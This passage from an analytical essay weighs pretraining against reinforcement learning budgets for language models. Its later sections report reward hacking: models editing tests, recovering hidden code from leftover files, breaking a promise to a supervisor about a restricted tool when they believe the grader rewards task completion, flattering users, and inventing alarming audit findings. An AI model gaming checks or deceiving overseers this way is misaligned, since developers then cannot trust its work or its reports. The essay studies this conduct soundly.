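Ord's other argument, in the essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), is about how much a model can learn from each token. He measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, a model could learn at most about 16 bits from each token, the information needed to pick one out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Common tokens are easier to guess, which lowers the average to about 11 bits. A partly trained model can also predict much of the text from context, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

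With a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit for an entire rollout. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this gives exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.01, a success would be very informative (6.6 bits), but it happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries just 0.014 bits because the model was almost certain to fail. The average is 0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.014, or about 0.08 bits. For rollouts of 10,000 tokens:

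| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per token | Information in a pretraining token, relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 64,000 times |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 370,000 times |

One of Khatri and colleagues' training steps, with 768 rollouts, therefore provides at most 768 bits. A model in pretraining gets that much from about 256 tokens, which is less than a page of text. The gap per FLOP is a third larger than the gap in the table, because generating and training on a token takes about 8N FLOP, compared with 6N in pretraining. The gap is also much larger for agents. Ord guesses that a task at the edge of o3's abilities takes about a million output tokens, in which case pretraining would provide 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning at a 50% success rate.

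These numbers alone can't explain a shallower slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same progress, its curve would lie further to the right on a logarithmic chart but would be just as steep. For the slope to be lower, RL has to become less efficient as training continues, which happens when rollouts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute gives only 10 times more steps and the slope halves. The effect was milder in Cheng, Huang and colleagues' runs, where GPU-hours grew as the number of steps to the power 1.4. Rollout length could account for some of the difference between RL and pretraining, but even a halved slope is much less than the threefold difference in Ord's estimate.

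### What the bits are worth

The count is an upper limit on what a model can learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into it. A model may not absorb everything available, and some of it is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Whether an attempt at a task succeeded, however, nearly always matters for that task.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) bases its reply on that difference. RL can produce large gains within a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes visible gains within ten, which would be practically impossible in pretraining. The essay's explanation is that the little information RL supplies is all about success, while the much larger amount from pretraining is mostly unrelated to the task.

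It also points out that supervised training on a model's own successful attempts gives a signal for every token but works less well than RL. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model generated those attempts itself. Training on them adds little information beyond which ones succeeded, and RL gets that from the reward.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) uses a simplified model of learning that gives a clearer idea of how few bits may be enough. It studies models that have to work out whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Some training examples show every step, and others give only the answer. The models easily learn the step-by-step method but can't learn to produce the answer in one step, so they are right only half the time when they skip the steps.

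Suppose a pretrained model uses the long method in 20% of attempts. It is always right in those and right in half of the rest, so its accuracy is 60%. If a developer keeps only the correct attempts, a third of them use the long method, and a model trained on them will use it a third of the time. Repeating the process raises this to a half, then two thirds, then 80%, when accuracy reaches 90%. The training only changed how often the model used each of its two methods. RL could not have produced this improvement if the model hadn't learned the long method in pretraining.

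The same condition probably applies to real tasks, though they are less tidy. According to the essay on information efficiency, RL provides too few bits of information to teach a language from scratch and works only when the base model is already close to succeeding. Developers use mid-training to bring it closer, so part of the compute behind an RL gain goes into next-token training.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information mainly affects how broadly a model improves. In his view, RL can make a model extremely good at the tasks it practises, while pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody was aiming for. Amodei, by contrast, expects wider RL training to generalize as GPT-2 did. He compares early RL on mathematics competitions to GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow collection of text and generalized poorly. Neither gives measurements that would settle the question. The answer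 affects demand for compute because, if Ord is right, a developer would have to pay for RL separately in every field.

### Denser feedback

The one-bit limit comes from the pass-or-fail reward, and developers can use richer feedback. Partial credit is the simplest form, though Ord doubts that a finer score would give a model more than a few useful bits. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that the single-number reward is the bottleneck and that many environments already produce much richer feedback. For example, when a program fails, the error message and the list of failed tests help show what went wrong.

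Another option is on-policy distillation, the method DeepSeek used to combine its specialist models. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes ordinary RL as teaching a fixed number of bits per attempt, regardless of its length. In distillation, a stronger teacher model grades every token. Chris McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that the company's model reached 70% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU-hours instead of the 17,920 that RL needed.

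A tenfold saving is large, but it would have been far larger if useful learning were proportional to bits of feedback, because grading every token provides thousands of times more feedback than a single reward. Distillation also requires a teacher that is already better at the task, and the GPU-hours exclude those used to train it. A developer at the frontier often has no such teacher, so distillation will reduce the compute needed to catch up more than the compute needed to get further ahead.

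### Accuracy, loss and task length

Researchers usually report pretraining's returns as a fall in prediction loss, RL's returns as a rise in test accuracy, and progress on agents as an increase in the length of tasks they can complete, so the slopes of the three curves aren't comparable.

Suppose a model's odds of success on any question rise by a factor of 2.7 with each tenfold increase in compute, and the length of the tasks it can complete doubles. Here is how the same progress looks on an easy test, a hard test and a measure of task length:

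| Compute | Easy test | Hard test | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 73% | 12% | 30 minutes |
| 100 | 88% | 27% | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50% | 2 hours |

The gains shrink from 23 points to 7 on the easy test but grow from 7 to 23 on the hard one. Measured by task length, which has no upper limit, they double each time. Comparing RL on the easy test with pretraining on the hard one would therefore suggest that RL's returns were falling sharply, even though the improvement is the same.

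Prediction loss averages over every kind of text, so a fall of 0.05 might greatly improve a model's performance in one subject and make no difference in another. RL doesn't train a model to predict web text, so even a very successful run might show no improvement on this measure.

Task length is also a difficult measure of returns, because its slope varies so much along a single curve. At the low-cost end of METR's curves, Ord sees some slopes of 5 or more on logarithmic axes. With a slope of 5, doubling the compute lets the model complete tasks 32 times as long. The curves flatten at higher costs. Some of the early steepness probably comes from cutting agents off before they finish.

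A common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, would remove part of the problem. The index combines many benchmarks, and Epoch AI, which maintains it, reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. But new models combine more pretraining, more RL and better methods, so a developer can't use the index to work out which of them was worth the money.

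### A fair comparison

A proper test would start from one model and one compute budget, and add the same amount of compute either to pretraining, followed by the same RL, or to RL alone. It would compare success on the same unseen tasks, with the same number of tokens allowed per answer. Otherwise RL would get credit for improvements that come from longer answers, which users pay for. The test would also have to count the compute used for generation as well as training, use a well-tuned recipe for both stages, and repeat the comparison at several budgets, because a single budget shows only the current return, not how quickly it falls.

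*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* comes closest to a direct comparison because it measures the effects of both stages on the same outcome, pass@1. For a given amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each increase in RL compute. The slope of the RL curve had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, which mattered more for this gain than the number of parameters.

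If that holds for frontier models, RL has no single slope to compare with pretraining's. OpenAI's curves for o1 and o3 describe RL on the base models the company used, and better base models might have made them steeper. The experiments also found that the best share of compute for RL rises with the total budget, which is hard to reconcile with RL's returns falling much faster than pretraining's.

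## How a budget should be split between pretraining and reinforcement learning

At the best split, a little more compute would improve the final model equally in either stage. That split depends on how quickly added compute improves the model in each stage, and on how the stages interact, since RL starts from the base model that pretraining produces.

### The best split with log-linear returns

As an illustration, suppose that both stages have log-linear returns and don't affect each other. If P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute, performance is a constant plus

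a log P + b log R

where a and b are the slopes of the two curves and P + R is the budget. A small extra amount of pretraining compute improves performance in proportion to a/P, and the same amount of RL compute does so in proportion to b/R. At the best split the two are equal, so R/P = b/a and

best RL share = b/(a + b)

Ord estimates that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same improvement. On that estimate, pretraining's slope is three times RL's, and the best share for RL is 25% of the compute budget. This share doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so a developer with ten times as much compute should use ten times as much for each. Weak returns therefore reduce RL's share, but its compute still grows with the budget.

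If better methods doubled RL's slope, the best share for RL would be 40%. Cursor probably used more compute for RL than Moonshot used for pretraining. That split would be best only if RL had the steeper curve, which is possible for a model that specializes in programming.

Missing the best split by a moderate amount isn't very expensive. With slopes of 3 to 1, this is how much more compute a developer would need to match the performance of the 25% split:

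| RL share | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | none |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 73% |

A developer that splits its compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore hasn't necessarily found that the two slopes are equal. Its slopes could be the same as Ord's, in which case the equal split would lose the equivalent of an eighth of its compute.

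The rule gives the same share if the budget is in dollars, because a higher price per FLOP only changes the constant. But RL's share of the FLOP is then different. If a FLOP of RL costs three times as much as a FLOP of pretraining, spending 25% of the money on RL buys only 10% of the total FLOP.

### What a ceiling changes

Now suppose that RL follows a saturating curve towards a fixed ceiling, while pretraining keeps its log-linear returns. In this second illustration, RL contributes

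G × R/(R + M)

where G is the largest possible gain from RL and M is the RL compute that achieves half of it. I.e. this is the saturating curve with a steepness of 1. The constants in the table (M = 25 and G = 4a/3, with natural logarithms) make the best share 25% for a budget of 100:

| Budget | Best RL compute without a ceiling | Best RL compute with a fixed ceiling | RL share with a fixed ceiling |
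|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 144 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 537 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 1,784 | 2% |

With the ceiling, the optimal amount of RL compute still grows with the total budget, but eventually only about threefold for each tenfold increase. RL's share would therefore shrink until it was again a minor part of training.

Assuming a fixed ceiling on RL's gain is pessimistic, because a larger budget also allows a better base model, which could raise that ceiling. If the RL compute needed to reach half of the maximum gain rises in proportion to pretraining compute, only the ratio of RL to pretraining compute matters, and the best share for RL is again the same at every budget. RL's long-run share therefore depends heavily on whether more pretraining raises its ceiling.

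### An experiment with chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact by training small models to play chess. Chess required little enough compute to repeat the whole process many times, and a program can check every move exactly.

The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games people had played online. The models learned to predict the next move, which they wrote as four tokens that gave the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check. Supervised fine-tuning then taught them to reason before choosing a move by writing out possible continuations, entirely in chess moves. In the RL stage, the models attempted puzzles with a single correct solution and received a reward of 1 only if they found every move.

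The main results come from 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. The team pretrained models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), stopped at various points, and ran 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL from each.

RL takes 10N FLOP per token here, compared with 6N for pretraining, when a frozen copy of the model checks each rollout. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also counts one rollout token as 5/3 of a pretraining token. A chess RL step had 2,048 rollouts of up to 3,072 tokens, so it could use as much compute as pretraining on 10.5 million tokens, or 20 pretraining steps.

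### The joint law

The researchers fitted this law to pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/10²⁰)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the RL compute in FLOP. The score is f(L) when C is 10²⁰, because the logarithm is then zero. The function g is the slope of this log-linear law.

For f, the best fit was an exponential curve, approximately 0.031 + 130e^(−12.85L). A separate fit predicts the score before RL from the same loss. For three illustrative losses, the two formulas give:

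| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

The same amount of RL produces a larger gain when it starts from a better base model. The final score also correlates more strongly with pretraining loss as the amount of RL increases, with a rank correlation of 0.93 after 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 after 10²⁰ FLOP.

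The slope g, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, rises with the logarithms of both pretraining tokens T and parameters N. To test the law, the researchers refitted it four times, leaving out one model size each time. In these fits, ten times more pretraining tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times more parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

The law predicted the results of runs left out of the fit with a typical error of 1.9 points, or 1.0 when it used each run's measured pretraining loss. The error rose to 4.8 points when the law predicted the 680-million-parameter model's results from those of the three smaller models.

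### How the best share changes with the budget

For the 20-million-parameter model, the runs with the best pass@1 for their total compute used 5% of that compute for RL at small budgets and 32% at large ones. At small budgets, pretraining longer before starting RL gave better results, because extra RL couldn't make up for too little pretraining.

Part of that increase comes from keeping the model small. Extra pretraining text improves a model of fixed size less and less, so RL looks better by comparison, but a developer with a larger budget would normally train a larger model. To account for this, the researchers used the fitted law to score about 400 ways of splitting each of 260 budgets, for 13 model sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters. The best RL share rose from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice to about 28% at the budget where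 the 680-million-parameter model did.

The simple rule helps explain the increase. More pretraining tokens make RL's slope steeper, which raises b. Pretraining loss also approaches a floor, estimated at 0.41 for chess, which eventually lowers a. Both changes raise b/(a + b).

But the law doesn't include a ceiling for RL, so it can't show the share falling even if the share would fall in practice. Only the 20-million-parameter model's runs were long enough to flatten, so all the evidence on ceilings comes from them. Across ten of these runs, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%. It was higher after better pretraining, and differences in pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. The fixed ceiling in the earlier table is therefore probably too pessimistic, at least for chess.

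The exact shares are uncertain because a wide range of splits gives almost the same score. The researchers marked all the splits within half a point of the best one, but their law's typical error is several times larger than half a point. The whole range moved upwards as the budget grew, so the upward trend is better supported than the exact shares.

RL didn't noticeably change the best way to divide pretraining compute between parameters and tokens. The best number of tokens stayed close to what the usual pretraining rule gives for the compute left after RL.

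### From chess to language

The largest chess runs used less than 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the largest language-model runs of 2025 used at least 500,000 times as much. Chess also differs from language in ways that affect the split. The chess models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens and needed no knowledge of the world, and their pretraining loss fell much faster with extra data than a language model's does.

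The shares are also measured in FLOP, not dollars. RL for the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s for 2,000 steps, which is around 1% of the chips' peak speed or less. A model that small can't make full use of a modern chip, but RL is slower than pretraining on large models too. Each FLOP of RL therefore costs more, so RL's best share of FLOP would be lower for a developer with a budget in dollars.

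To see whether the pattern holds for text, the researchers pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages. They saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then ran RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after the same RL, and the slope of the RL curve again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. These results support the two main parts of the law, but they don't show whether the best RL share rises with the budget, because the researchers tested only one model size.

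Cursor found a similar relationship on a larger model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes giving a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, mostly on code, followed by a little fine-tuning and identical RL runs. Models with lower loss before RL reached higher reward after the same number of RL steps. The comparison has only three data points and leaves out the compute used for continued pretraining, so a developer would still need to know whether using that compute for additional RL would have raised the reward more.

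### Whether RL adds abilities

The case for a larger RL share is weaker if RL can only make a model more reliable at things it can already do. Researchers test this by comparing pass@k for a large number of attempts, k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

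*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given one attempt per problem, but that the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

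Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success on hard problems. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the abilities of current RL-trained models come from the base model and are limited by it. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's solutions expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

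Nvidia's ProRL project (2025), by contrast, reported that RL could expand what a model can solve. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with measures to keep its attempts varied. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, later examined its models question by question in *The Invisible Leash*. With up to thousands of attempts per question, the second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Both models solved another 2,388.

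Some of ProRL's gains remained even at the largest number of attempts tested, including on BoxNet (planning how to move boxes to their targets), a set of simple visual patterns, and one version of graph colouring. On other tasks, RL mainly improved reliability. On another graph-colouring test, for example, RL raised the success rate with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but the model could solve every problem within 2,048 attempts both before and after RL.

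Longer training doesn't necessarily help. When Wu and colleagues followed a different 1.5-billion-parameter run on olympiad problems, the number of newly solved questions fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number the model could no longer solve rose from 22 to 61.

### Gains and losses at 1,024 attempts

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both outcomes, sometimes for the same model. They compared success with one attempt and with 1,024:

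| Model and RL training | Test | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@1024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, mathematics | AIME 2024 | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |
| Qwen3 14B, mathematics | AIME 2025 | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
| Qwen3 14B, mathematics | CodeContests | 20% → 26% | 63% → 64% |
| Qwen3 14B, mathematics and programming | CodeContests | 20% → 32% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen3 14B, mathematics | BoxNet | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |
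| Gemma 3 12B, mathematics | BoxNet | 9% → 7% | 16% → 30% |

The AIME differences are too small to mean much. Each year's competition has only 30 questions, and the fall on AIME 2024 comes from two questions, one that the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and another that it had solved once. The BoxNet gains are more convincing. On one question, Gemma succeeded in none of 1,024 attempts before RL and in 749 afterwards.

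Even that doesn't prove that RL created a new strategy. Cheng, Huang and colleagues show mathematically that RL can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. A test with 1,024 attempts will almost certainly miss a useful strategy that appears once in 100,000 attempts, but RL on related problems can make that strategy common.

They also sorted each model's 16 solutions to each question by method. RL reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's solutions used a method absent from the base model's 16. A larger sample from the base model might have included some of those methods.

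The chess experiments show RL's effects in more detail, because the researchers could calculate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. If RL had only exaggerated the existing differences in probability uniformly, applying one exponent to all the old probabilities would have reproduced the new ones. The best exponent accounted for only 17% of the change by step 750.

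Cursor saw no trade-off between average performance and the best result from several attempts. Both improved on held-out programming tasks during Composer 2's RL. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions. The training could also have been making rare solutions more common, as in Cheng, Huang and colleagues' theory.

### What this means for the split

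It may not matter much to a developer whether RL creates a new ability or makes a very rare one reliable. A method that works once in 100,000 attempts is of little use in a product, so RL that makes it work half the time is worth paying for. The base model still matters, because if pretraining raises the chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the average number of rollouts needed to find the first success falls from 10,000 to 100.

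Even if the base model's pass@k were a hard limit, RL would usually still have plenty of room to raise pass@1. Yue and colleagues compared six RL methods and found that the trained model's pass@1 was always more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Extra RL compute won't necessarily close that gap, since the gains from a training recipe can level off well before the limit.

The best split also depends on how people will use the model. In the chess experiments, RL steadily improved pass@1, but it left pass@16 nearly flat or slightly lower for all except the smallest model, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise pass@16. If users make one attempt and can't easily check the answer, pass@1 is the better measure, which favours RL. A company that can run many attempts and check them automatically, for example with a proof checker or good software tests, benefits more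 from a higher pass@k and would have reason to put more of its budget into pretraining.

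## What limits reinforcement learning besides compute

To put half its training budget into RL, a developer needs not only chips but also tasks that are hard enough to teach the model something and rewards that the model can't easily cheat. Even then, a run can take months however many chips the developer has, because each update starts from the result of the one before.

### Running out of useful tasks

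During RL, Composer 2.5 began solving most of its training problems, according to Cursor. It could no longer learn from those problems, so Cursor selected harder tasks and created new ones throughout the run. In total, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

One way to create training tasks is feature deletion. An agent receives a real codebase with a large set of tests and removes the code for one feature, leaving the rest of the program working. The model in training must then restore the feature. Suppose the codebase is a calendar program with 400 tests, and deleting the code for repeating events makes 12 of them fail. The model succeeds if it writes new code that passes those 12. The program's original developers have already done the most laborious work, writing a reliable check.

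Developers can also turn old software changes into tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe one public collection, SWE-rebench, which starts from 450,000 proposed changes to Python projects. A language model works out how to install each project, and a program then runs the tests before and after the original fix. A task is valid only if at least one test fails beforehand, every failing test passes afterwards, and nothing that worked has broken. After all filtering, 21,336 tasks remain, less than 5% of the starting number. SWE-smith, another pipeline, gets more tasks out of each project by planting bugs in working code.

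DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. At 48 problems per step, as in Khatri and colleagues' standard run, the set would last 514 steps before any task repeated. Tan and colleagues found that a model can train on the same problems up to 25 times without much harm. That would make the set last about 12,800 steps, but many of the tasks would become too easy long before then.

Compute is a good substitute for human task-writers in programming, as long as there are codebases with decent tests to start from, but the supply of these is limited. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed startups just to get another private codebase. Developers can also use compute to select problems of suitable difficulty, which makes a small set more useful. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 problems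 for one RL stage of Qwen3, but the problems had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach. Finding such problems takes a lot of filtering and many trial attempts.

Tasks that are cheap to generate may not teach models what users need. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, described the pessimistic case to Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Models might become extremely good at anything people put into a training environment but still be held back by a persistent gap between those environments and real work. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because RL already generalizes to some extent in practice.

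### What environments cost

In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel put the price of a copied website, in which agents learn to do things like ordering food, at about $20,000. OpenAI had bought hundreds of them for ChatGPT Agent. Here is how many such websites various amounts of compute spending would buy:

| Compute | Estimated cost | Equivalent in copied websites |
|---|---|---|
| RL for MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.9 million | 45 |
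| RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $2.6 million | 130 |
| RL for Grok 4, if it was half of training | $245 million | about 12,000 |
| OpenAI's research compute in 2025 | $9 billion | 450,000 |

If OpenAI bought 500 websites, it paid $10 million, about 0.1% of what it spent on research compute. For a company of Xiaomi's size, the same purchase would cost several times as much as its RL run.

Websites are only a small part of what the laboratories buy. They also pay firms that recruit doctors, lawyers, finance professionals and other experts to design tasks, write model answers and set grading criteria. Kourabi and Patel think Surge, the largest of these firms, has revenue close to $1 billion a year. That revenue comes from several laboratories and covers much more than RL environments, so total spending on tasks is probably well below spending on compute, but not trivial. None of these figures includes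 the salaries of a laboratory's own staff.

For a single task, the comparison depends on how often the model attempts it. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with 40 billion active parameters that makes 16 attempts of 200,000 tokens each uses about 10¹⁸ FLOP. This takes a little under three H100-hours at 10% of peak speed and costs about $6, so the price of one website would pay for about 3,500 such groups of attempts. If the site supports 100 different tasks, the model would have to go through all of them 35 times before the compute cost more than the site. However, the developer buys a website only once and can reuse it for later models.

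### Scoring without doing the task

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing a check, which never matches the intended task exactly. A model that passes without doing the intended work is reward hacking. Cursor disclosed two cases from Composer 2.5, both connected with its synthetic tasks. In each, the model was supposed to work out missing code but instead recovered information about it from other files in the environment. Rewarding this teaches the model to search for leftover information. Patel and Kourabi report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code.

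RL spreads such tricks quickly. Suppose that 1% of attempts use a loophole that always works, and the other 99% are honest and succeed 20% of the time. If a developer trains a model only on the successful attempts, the odds of using the loophole rise fivefold in each round. The loophole's share of attempts goes from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and then 86%. On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time, a single round takes it from 1% to 50%. Harder tasks keep a strong model learning, but they also give cheating a larger advantage over honest attempts.

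The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes the same process for any trait. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's share = Cov(w, s) / w̄

Here, s is 1 for attempts with the trait and 0 for the rest, w is an attempt's chance of success, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, s), is positive when attempts with the trait succeed more often. In the first round above, the covariance is 0.0079 and w̄ is 0.208, so the share of attempts with the trait rises by 3.8 percentage points, from 1% to 4.8%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in a simple simulation of GRPO training, where the trait tended to accompany better answers but was never rewarded itself. The equation still tracked the trait's level closely. Training can't make a trait more common if no attempt shows it.

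More compute makes it more likely that at least one attempt will find a loophole in the reward. If a model finds a loophole once in 100,000 attempts, it has about an even chance of finding it in a run of 100 steps with 768 rollouts each, and will probably find it several times in a run of 1,000 steps.

Developers use some of their compute for better checking. Cursor used AI agents that monitored the training to diagnose its two cases, and Xiaomi spent 12.7% of its RL budget for MiMo-V2.6-Pro on AI graders. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistake. If a grader accepts 5% of bad solutions at random, a second independent check reduces that to 0.25%. If it always accepts the same trick, repeating the check doesn't help, and somebody has to notice the problem and fix the environment. Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 partly by improving its environments and making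 the reward signals clearer, according to Patel and Kourabi.

### Learning to please the grader

A model could also learn something more general than a loophole. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model that has learned to skip difficult tests may have no notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly whenever good behaviour scores well.

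A model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to do what the developer wants behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated these two motives by changing what models believed. They took saved versions of a model from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy on documents with those preferences swapped. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, it must give the grader's preferences more weight than the users'. The researchers repeated the test with the developer's leadership in place of the users.

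During RL, the models increasingly sided with the grader on coding tests. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, also covers a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. It broke the promise in this share of attempts:

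| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty scored well, so an ordinary honesty test could easily have made it look like the better model.

It isn't known how general this result is. A December 2026 course project by vigji, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. The difference might be because Olmo 3 had little RL by the standards of the largest developers, or because of its size or its training tasks.

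Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, tries to explain why traits like this spread. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. If a developer divides the same compute among 100 environments instead of one, the model gets a hundredth as much practice at a trick that works in only one of them, but it can practise working out what the grader rewards in all of them. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training similarly lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end, even when it is very rare at the start.

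This is awkward for developers, because they usually add varied tasks to address both a shortage of tasks and narrow tricks. Højmark and colleagues add that more tasks may not remove reward-seeking once it's there, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets the full reward. Extra RL compute doesn't fix this either, and in the o3 run it seems to have made the problem worse. Developers can at least use compute to run tests like Højmark and colleagues' on saved versions of a model during training.

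### Tasks without an automatic check

A strategy memo or an essay has no test suite, so developers usually have a second model grade the answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. OpenAI, for example, had over 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, a collection of medical questions. Patel and Kourabi expect rubrics to make RL usable in many more fields, but call RL in these fields more volatile. They attribute GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users partly to RL on data about which answers users preferred.

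The clearest recent evidence comes from Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models and find hidden behaviour that the researchers had planted. They tried several rewards:

- A score for how concerning the findings were. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings.
- A pass-or-fail reward on models with planted behaviour. This went wrong too. With these two rewards, the auditor learned either to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.
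- A comparison, where a judge looks at two investigations of the same model and picks the better one. This was harder to game.

The comparison worked well only when the training also included models that were hiding nothing, which kept false alarms down. The small auditor then scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. So RL can work without a simple automatic check, but designing the reward took several attempts. The researchers also knew what each model was hiding, and there is no equivalent known answer for grading a strategy memo.

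OpenAI has used RL to train models on beneficial traits and reports that their behaviour also improved in other ways, which is encouraging for judged rewards in general.

A model can't simply supply its own standard for grading. In a toy project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model reward its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts, but they ended up producing different kinds of answers, including strings of hyphenated nonsense and an answer that included full marks for itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, told Dwarkesh Patel that models still can't check themselves well enough, and named this as one thing that might hold progress back. In these fields, the quality of the grader's judgment limits how much more grading compute can help, and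 people still have to supply much of that judgment.

### Updates take time

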